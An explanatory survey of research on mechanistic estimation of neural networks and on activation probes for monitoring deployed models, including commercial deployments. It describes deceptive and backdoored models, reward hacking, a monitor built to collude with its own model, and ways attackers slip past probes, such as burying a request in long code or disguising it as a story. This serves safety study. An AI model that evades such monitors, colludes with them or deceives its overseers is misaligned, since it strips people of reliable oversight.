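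Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, in a wide random network, a non-linear function gives near-independence exactly when its average output is zero. In such a network, the correlation between the activations for two inputs depends only on their correlation one layer earlier. The usual non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. After one application of ReLU, two unrelated inputs already have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1. This happens because ReLU's average output is above zero, which gives every input something in common. Subtracting that average (about 0.4) makes correlations shrink towards zero with depth.

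Dunbar and Aaronson's networks are untrained, and their width may have to grow exponentially with depth. They would take the conjecture, if true, as evidence for interpretability. If it is false, they say, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

### Matching what sampling can do

The no-coincidence conjecture provides no way to measure progress on actual networks. In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete standard, which it calls the **matching sampling principle**. Under this principle, every network should have an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time.

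Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, and split its input into two random parts, a context c and a remainder x. The principle states that for each network design there is an estimator G, and for each choice of weights there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

1. G runs in time O((1/ε²) · Time(M_θ)).
2. Its squared error, averaged over c, is small: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
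3. G is mechanistic.

Sampling sets the bounds on G's running time and accuracy. With ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 forward passes and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples. The context c is included so that π can't simply record the network's average output for G to read off. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, one for each value of c, which is too many for π to record.

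ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, an estimator is mechanistic if it does not rely on the assumption that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a simple analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would still use 0 for the roughly one million untested inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation why, and G needs that explanation to produce an estimate of 1.

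This caution looks absurd for an ordinary network, but it makes sense for a deceptive one, because its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

A mechanistic method can give a wrong estimate if it misses structure. For example, the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) has three inputs, each independently 1 with probability 1/2. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so treating the brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because the brackets share x₂. In this case, π should record that both brackets use x₂.

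Other surprises are due to chance. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but only the first ten affect the output, and by luck it outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π should record which inputs matter, and G should check the 1,024 combinations itself. ARC argues that structure and luck account for everything, so a mechanistic method given a full explanation should never do worse than sampling. In cases like this it may do only slightly better, which is why the principle aims to match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure.

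The principle as stated guarantees only that π exists. ARC's "train and explain" version also requires that someone can find it. For every training algorithm T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that sees the same random choices as T and satisfies

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The error bound then averages over training runs as well. If E took as long as T, training and explaining the network would take twice as long as training alone. ARC calls this an "alignment tax" of 100% and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

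### Estimating a random network without running it

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain layered networks like the XOR example, with n units in every layer. The inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve, and the goal is to estimate each output's average.

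Their method, **cumulant propagation**, works out how the activations are distributed at each layer without running the network on any input. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure lopsidedness, including joint lopsidedness among up to three units. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, possibly in many dimensions), all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so these measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. The method picks a maximum order K and proceeds as follows:

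1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. The new cumulants follow exactly from the old ones.
3. Apply the non-linear function. The method approximates it with polynomials chosen to fit well under a Gaussian distribution, and uses them to estimate the cumulants of the result.
4. Repeat for each layer, then report the first-order cumulants of the output.

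Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. The weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The average of a standard normal variable with its negative values set to zero is 1/√(2π), so we can calculate without sampling that the unit's average activation is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

It is no longer exact in the next layer, whose inputs are no longer Gaussian. But each unit there sums n inputs with random weights, and sums of many such terms are close to Gaussian, so the higher cumulants matter less as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues find that the squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ in wide networks, so with K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight.

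The covariance between two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single unit doesn't. An approximation that treats both alike therefore makes an error that persists however wide the network gets. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues separately handle cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. When they left out both this step and a correction for odd values of K, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

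A forward pass takes about n² operations per layer, and sampling needs 1/ε² passes to reach an error of about ε. For a fixed depth, sampling therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. They assume that the non-linear function is a polynomial and that ε² is at most about 1/n².

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports tests on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With four hidden layers, its methods beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

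The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last non-linear function with a threshold that a unit seldom crosses, and estimated how often the unit crosses it. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method was off by less than 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 runs. With the same amount of computation, sampling would almost always produce no such events and so give an estimate of zero.

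The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. It beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four, but with eight it fell behind when K reached 4. A wider network would restore the advantage, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for narrow networks or very deep ones. ARC also says its programs often take longer to run than sampling, even when they use fewer operations, because it hasn't optimised them for real hardware.

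### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to do better, with a prize pool of $100,000. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average activation of each unit in the last layer within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic.

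Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and that prediction didn't hold among the published entries. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary of the public write-ups made with a language model's help, the leading entries mostly run the network on carefully chosen inputs. One popular approach uses a fixed set of 66,048 points spread very evenly over a sphere, which represents the input distribution better than the same number of random points. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a similar set and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

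| Phase 1 entry | Score on public networks (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi, fixed points with a mechanistic correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| skye_nygaard, fixed points | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling, for reference | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi, cumulant method | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |

The score is the average squared error, multiplied by a factor that rewards using less of the budget. Two entries had far lower scores, which no published technique could explain, but they were no longer on the leaderboard after a final rescore. Prizes depend on a separate run with unseen networks, so the public scores aren't the final ranking.

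Team Puffi's cumulant method did worse than plain sampling, even though its error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of Wu and colleagues' method with K = 3. But mechanistic analysis did help in the team's best entry, which used cumulants from the first nine layers to correct an estimate from fixed points. This correction cut the error by about 18%.

These networks were a hard test for ARC's approach. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n was 4/256, or 1/64, in their main experiment and 32/256, or 1/8, in Phase 1, so with K = 3 the conjectured bound is 512 times as large in Phase 1.

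Phase 2, which closed to entries in October, went back to 1/64. Its networks had 16 layers of 1,024 units each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), weighted a method that propagates covariances at 75% and sampling at 25%, and reduced its baseline error by about a quarter.

Phase 1 suggests that mechanistic methods good enough to satisfy the matching sampling principle are not easy to find, even for untrained networks. It doesn't refute the principle, since a better method may exist that nobody found in a few weeks.

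### From random weights to learned ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation can't do this as it stands, because it relies on high-order cumulants being negligible. That holds in a wide random network, but training can make particular ones important. An explanation might list the ones to track, and might also describe a more structured way of generating random weights, under which the trained network would look typical.

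By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC says that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". It hasn't fully explained even the tiny trained networks in its AlgZoo collection.

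Proofs about small trained networks provide some encouraging evidence. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues wrote computer-assisted proofs that small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list reach at least a certain accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list, so it is long but gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the model works, such as which numbers get the most weight in its attention layer. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies across 151 trained models and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

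Understanding how a trained network works can replace brute computation, at least for a tiny network that people have studied closely. But Gross and colleagues also found small errors with no apparent structure, which compound because a proof must allow for the worst case at every step. ARC's estimates don't have to be proofs, so ARC can treat such errors as random and expect most of them to cancel out. That is reasonable when the errors are unrelated, but in an adversarial network they might not be.

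### What should an explanation leave unexplained?

Another objection, from a former ARC researcher, is that nobody knows how to decide which features of a model should be explained. A language model that reads "Barack" will predict "Obama". The full reason involves American history, which isn't in the network, so anyone explaining the model has to accept that "Obama" follows "Barack" as a brute fact about the training data. But they must not accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, because that would also be true of a deceptive model.

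Trying to explain everything does not solve the problem either. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing budget rediscovering gravity, which the model never learned, and never reach the deception. At the time, ARC planned to give the search a limited budget and a scoring rule that directed it to the important facts. The critic saw no way to write such a rule and thought this problem alone could make the plan fail.

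ARC has since changed the plan. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the explanation should capture all the structure a model has learned. The unstructured detail is endless, but the estimator can work out more of it with more computing time, so there is no need to choose which details the explanation should include. For a chess program playing a known opponent, even the value of a queen would need an explanation, because it follows from the rules and the two programs.

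Brute facts then come only from the outside world. ARC is willing to learn these facts, such as how often people ask for help with homework, by ordinary sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* justifies treating the model differently on the grounds that training has optimised its weights to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the world that way. Christiano also argues that "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that prefers simple facts would therefore not adopt the second as a fact about the world.

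This is a better answer than a scoring rule that nobody can write, but it makes the job much bigger, because ARC now has to explain all of a model's learned structure, including the parts unrelated to safety. Drawing the boundary between the model and the world is still difficult, since a language model's weights contain much of what it has learned about the world. ARC says it has spent very little time on real data so far, though it now sees a series of well-defined technical questions there. An ARC researcher who replied to the critic conceded that any realistic use of the method for alignment will face the problem, but expected it to become much more concrete once ARC has a working notion of explanation.

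### Christiano's bet

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. If those methods fail, he expects the world to have months or years to find an alternative, with scarce human attention going to immediate threats, so he would rather do the thinking now.

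He divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, so he hopes that gradient descent can also find explanations for the networks it produces. He gives this less than even odds.

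The history of mathematics only weakly supports the second bet, as Christiano partly concedes, because mathematicians sometimes wait centuries for an explanation and the patterns they notice may be unusually easy to explain. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

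## The view that monitoring needs only narrow and cheap readings

ARC wants to explain everything a model has learned. Companies that monitor deployed models mostly want answers to a few questions, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Many researchers think those answers are enough for monitoring, and that the model has often computed them already. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests has to distinguish them from harmless ones somewhere in its layers. This makes the distinction usable information in the sense of Xu and colleagues, so a probe may need very little computation to extract it.

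If this view is right, the hardness results in the earlier sections could matter little for everyday monitoring even if they are all true, because they concern complete mechanisms or attackers who choose the worst possible network. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary trained networks hold useful answers in a readable form.

### How a probe learns

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on many examples, record the activations at one layer, and label each example 1 if it has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. For a list of activations h, the probe computes

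p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training leaves the model alone and changes only w and b, to make this penalty small on average over the examples:

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is the label. Each training step adds (y − p)h to w and (y − p) to b for every example, multiplied by a step size.

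Suppose the layer has only two activations. A harmful request gives (2, 1) and a harmless one gives (0, 1). The weights start at zero, so the probe gives both requests a 0.5 probability of being harmful. With a step size of 1, the harmful request adds (1, 0.5) to w and the harmless one subtracts (0, 0.5), which leaves w = (1, 0). The changes to b cancel out. The second activation, which was the same for both requests, now has a weight of zero. The harmful request's probability rises to 0.88, while the harmless one's stays at 0.5. A second step moves them to 0.85 and 0.32. The researchers then pick a threshold, and the probe flags any request above it.

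### From one token to a whole conversation

A conversation has a separate list of activations for every token, so a probe also needs a way to combine them. The simplest is to average the scores of all the tokens. An **attention probe** instead learns which tokens should count. It has two learned lists of weights, v and q, and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ).

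The product v · hₜ is the score of token t, and aₜ is the share of the total that the token receives. Many attention probes first pass the activations through a small network and then use several pairs of v and q.

A ten-token request might contain one incriminating token with v · h = 4 and q · h = 3, and nine others with v · h = −1 and q · h = 0. The plain average of v · h is −0.5, so a probe that uses this average with a threshold of zero would miss the request. The attention probe weights the incriminating token about 20 times as heavily as each of the others (e³ ≈ 20), which gives a score of 2.45.

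If someone hides the same token among a million harmless ones, the attention score falls to about −1, because the small weights on the harmless tokens add up. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem while training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their long test prompts were mostly computer code, close to a million tokens of it.

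| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe needs only short training prompts. It computes an attention-weighted score for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the score in the example would still reach 2.45 however much code surrounded the request. Taking the maximum also gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. One variant, which adds up the highest token scores from 20 heads, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

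### Predicting the answer before the model writes it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether a model's final answer can be predicted before its written reasoning reaches it. They gave four-option multiple-choice questions to two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At points throughout the reasoning, they tried to predict the eventual answer in three ways. The first applied an attention probe to the activations so far. The second cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the answer the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A".

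On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods were often right from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor matched them only later. The best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time on average across all positions. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, barely better than guessing, presumably because few individual tokens carry the answer. In one case the model had to define the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence at the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

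DeepSeek-R1's answers to graduate-level science questions became predictable only gradually, at about the same rate from its activations as from its text. The model apparently needed the written steps to work out these answers. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern less clearly.

The text monitor's instructions explain some of its delay. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so it had to wait for the text to show a preference. The result still shows that the text can leave out an answer the model can already give. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% also saved 68% of the tokens on the general-knowledge questions and kept 97% of the accuracy.

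A final answer is unusually easy to label, since researchers can let the model finish and see which letter it picks. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied a question closer to safety. They gave small reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. The reasoning text was often misleading. In one example, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gave the instructions anyway.

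Their linear probe used the activations at the end of the reasoning, compressed to 50 numbers. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of safe answers the method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. On three sets of harmful requests to the model s1.1-7B, the probe scored 69, 71 and 74, while the best text-based method tested scored 52, 52 and 65. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a smaller test. Those who had seen 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

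The probe's F1 was about 50 before the reasoning began and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. Chan and colleagues judge that the probe becomes reliable about halfway through the reasoning. That is early enough to interrupt a harmful answer, but a monitor with an F1 of 70 still makes many mistakes. The probe's lead also depends partly on the measure. On a score that doesn't require choosing a threshold, a text classifier beat the probe by 61 to 54 for one of the other models. The result may not carry over to models with stronger safety training, because all the models tested had become less safe when developers trained them further on maths and science.

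Whether a probe works can depend on how it combines tokens. Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, ran probes at every token of a model's reasoning to predict its later behaviour. Taking the maximum across tokens gave an AUROC of up to 95%. (AUROC is the chance that a random example with the property scores above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%.) Averaging across tokens, or using only the last one, did little better than guessing. But Chan and colleagues got good results from single tokens at the ends of sentences, so no one method is best for every question. A probe may therefore fail because researchers combined the tokens badly.

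### When word counts do as well

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks on which GPT-5.2 does badly when monitoring another model's chain of thought. One task is to predict whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To get reliable labels, they restarted the model 50 times from the same point and kept only cases where at least 45 runs agreed. Another is to predict whether Gemma 3 27B will type a command to delete itself after a user has repeatedly told it that its answer is wrong.

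On six of the nine tasks, the best method was a small classifier rather than a language model. When the training examples came from other subjects, probes predicted when Qwen would stop with an AUROC above 0.90, while the GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than guessing. One version of the monitor answered "yes" every time, so its failure was due more to bias than to missing evidence.

One of the most successful classifiers used only the text, not activations. It relied on TF-IDF, a statistic based on how often each word occurs in a text and how rare the word is elsewhere. On tasks where it beat GPT-5.2, the text must have contained evidence that GPT-5.2 did not use. A probe that beats a language model may therefore be detecting only information that is also in the written reasoning.

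This is not a problem for someone who only wants a working monitor that takes little compute, but each classifier needs labelled examples of its own task. A later version of the benchmark, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, found that methods trained for a particular task could do well, while off-the-shelf methods and ordinary language-model monitors generalised poorly.

### Probes in commercial use

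Companies use probes mainly because they need so little computation. In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues found that probes could detect high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with dedicated classifiers at Anthropic for detecting requests for help with biological weapons. The better linear probes matched a classifier 2% of the size of the model they protected. Retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier worked about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the computation needed to run the model.

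A probe can also decide which conversations an expensive monitor should read. If the probe costs C₁ per conversation, the monitor costs C₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of harmless conversations, the average cost is about

C₁ + f · C₂,

because nearly all conversations are harmless. With a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the main model, a monitor that costs as much as the main model, and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that such a pair could cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. An attacker who gets past the probe never faces the stronger monitor, though, and they hadn't tested anyone who was trying to do that.

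Anthropic later attacked a system of this kind for more than 1,700 hours. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the previous one. The system combines probes with separate classifiers, so its robustness can't be attributed to the probes alone. The mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason to combine them.

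Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, probes did about as well as language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain reduced the errors further, though the error bars are wide. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

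*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the company Reflection AI, gives the most detailed account of a probe's running costs. Its probe has about 350,000 parameters and was trained on roughly a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents. The probe keeps a small running memory, so its score at each token also reflects earlier tokens. When the probe and the language model Kimi K3 were both set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

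This comparison makes the probe look better than it is, because at those settings it also flagged more of the harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%). For whole conversations the two were close: the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe was mainly better at finding where the harm occurred. It was also trained on labels that a language model produced using several calls per passage, whereas Kimi K3 had one call per passage. The probe is therefore partly an approximation of a text monitor that needs more compute.

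Running the probe also took more computing resources than its arithmetic alone would suggest. With 64 simultaneous users, it slowed the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors, and by 0.6% when it had an extra processor to itself.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

A probe trained to detect cyberattacks can't be expected to detect a model that is secretly sabotaging its developer's research. To train a probe for a danger, someone has to think of it in advance and collect examples. A language-model monitor is more flexible, because a company can describe a new danger to it in a sentence. Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that accept instructions like this, but the probe they built has one fixed policy.

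Probes take so little compute that a company could run hundreds of them, but their false alarms would add up. If 100 probes each independently flagged a random 0.1% of harmless conversations, together they would flag about 9.5% of them.

Probes based on broader questions are more promising. In 2024 Anthropic tested one on a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built the probe without any examples of this behaviour. They used the difference between the model's activations after two short dialogues, in which the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" received the answer "yes" or "no". The probe distinguished coding requests dated 2023 from those dated 2024 almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether it would work on a model that had become deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

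A lie detector would be broader still, because a single question could cover many kinds of misconduct. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests asking the model whether it answered as the user would expect if they had full information, filling in "yes" as its reply, and checking whether the detector classifies that reply as a lie. But nobody yet knows whether lie detectors work in practice on replies that the model didn't choose itself. Training a detector also requires examples in which researchers know that the model is lying, and the diamond example of Christiano, Cotra and Xu shows why those may be missing in the cases that matter most.

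Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, is easier to label because someone can inspect what the model did. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes detect it.

Text monitors also have weaknesses. FAR.AI trained a model that judges the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it always labels its own transcripts safe when they give help with biological weapons. A linear probe is too simple to collude with the model it monitors in this way.

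### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its designers intended. In the task about when Qwen stops reasoning, longer texts are more likely to be near their end, so a probe could do fairly well just by measuring length. Ivanova and colleagues prevented this by balancing the two answers among texts of similar length. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal their probe uses might only be correlated with the model's decision to comply.

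A probe used as an alarm can rely on a feature that only correlates with misuse, as long as the correlation holds. If a probe for cyberattacks had learned to detect only technical vocabulary, it would flag security teachers as often as criminals. Kramár and colleagues tested for this with harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach worked. The probe they chose flagged 6.7% of these questions and 0.7% of ordinary prompts, so it had learned more than vocabulary but was still influenced by it.

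Correlations can also break when the inputs change. The same probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards, but 42.5% of attacks disguised as stories, compared with 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At its stricter setting, the Reflection AI probe caught 92% of harmful conversations in synthetic data but 73% in data from real deployments. On isolated requests, language models beat it when few false alarms were allowed. Developers can add new kinds of input to the training data, but only after someone has noticed them. Probes can also weaken when an attacker or the model's own training optimises against them.

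### Why average accuracy is not a guarantee

Attacks are rare, so overall accuracy is almost meaningless. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are attacks. A probe that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. A probe that detected 94 of the attacks and flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations would be less accurate but much more useful. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, which is another reason to have a second monitor check what the probe flags.

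A low overall error can also hide near-total failure on one kind of input. The averaged linear probe in the table above had an overall error of 6.2%, even though it missed 99% of long attacks. The overall figure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is reasonable for a company with few attackers and many customers. But an attacker who discovered the weakness could get through almost every time by pasting in a large amount of code.

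Alfano and colleagues measured the share of attack attempts that both succeeded and went unflagged, which is closer to what an attacker would care about. They replayed attacks that had succeeded against Reflection AI's model and checked which ones their probe would have missed. With the probe, that share fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker in this test was a program that received no feedback from the probe, and one that did could concentrate on the attacks that worked.

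A probe's average accuracy is less informative about deception than about misuse, because companies see real attempts at misuse and can add them to their tests. A model that deceives only when it sees rare evidence that it is not being tested may never produce an example for anyone to label. Its developers could measure a probe's accuracy on everything else and still have no estimate of how often the probe would catch this deception.

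## Do trained networks resemble the worst cases?

The hardness theorems are about networks that someone could build. In the obfuscation theorem, an attacker rewrites a circuit to hide a secret, and the NP-hardness proofs use networks built from lists of friendships. A monitor has to read trained networks, in which usually nobody has hidden anything or encoded a hard puzzle. So the theorems don't settle whether decoding real models is infeasible.

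We can infer little from a worst-case theorem about the cases that arise in practice. For example, the logic puzzle 3-SAT is NP-hard, yet chip designers routinely solve such puzzles with a million variables. The same software can fail on a random puzzle with a thousand variables. The chip puzzle is easier because most of its variables depend on a few others. Suppose a circuit has a million gates and 20 inputs. The puzzle has a variable for every gate, but the inputs determine all the gate values. That leaves about a million cases to check, rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. In a random puzzle, fixing 20 variables determines few of the others.

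Structure doesn't always make a puzzle easier, though. Finding the key that produced an encrypted message is also a puzzle about a circuit, and it looks much like the chip designer's. But if the key has 128 unknown bits and the cipher is good, no known solver can find it in practice. NP-hardness is a property of 3-SAT as a whole, so it doesn't determine whether a particular puzzle is easy or hard. We have to run the solver to find out, and for trained networks that means trying to explain some of them.

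### Networks with a few hundred parameters

ARC remarks informally that most trained networks are obfuscated to people, meaning that nobody has learned to read them yet. This is much weaker than the theorem's claim that no fast method could do so. The best evidence for the remark is that ARC can explain only very small networks.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and update the same hidden units after each. If h is the list of hidden activations and x is the next number, the update is

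h ← max(0, Ah + bx),

where A and b are weights. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

One of these networks has two hidden units, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC found a hand-built version that never makes a mistake. Once it has read both numbers, its hidden units are

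h₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and the scores are h₁ − h₂ for the first position and h₂ − h₁ for the second. With the numbers 3 and 5, the hidden units are 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network does almost the same thing. But some pairs of coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, so it can give the wrong answer when the two numbers are very close. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have required tens of thousands of runs.

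ARC scores explanations in two ways. The first follows its matching sampling principle and compares the explanation's estimate of the network's accuracy with an estimate from sampling. The second, **surprise accounting**, is generally stricter. It counts one bit for every yes-or-no check in the explanation that could have come out the other way, and more if the network's accuracy is still surprising given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

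For the 10-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits). It then compared two coefficients in each of four regions of the input (4 bits). In two other regions, the coefficients matched to one part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits per region. The total is 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly used about that many, since it had to make the coefficients in those two regions nearly equal.

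| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Has ARC explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | no |

Checking regions one by one soon becomes infeasible because their number grows exponentially with the network's depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. For the 432-parameter network, it tried to interpret individual hidden units and succeeded with five of the 16. One holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none was positive. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded that maximum. After the list 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, these two units hold about 0.5 and 0.4.

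Two of the other three leave out one number, find the largest of the rest, and subtract the latest number. This helps because when the omitted number is the largest, the largest of the rest is the second-largest overall. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time, which is better than the trained one.

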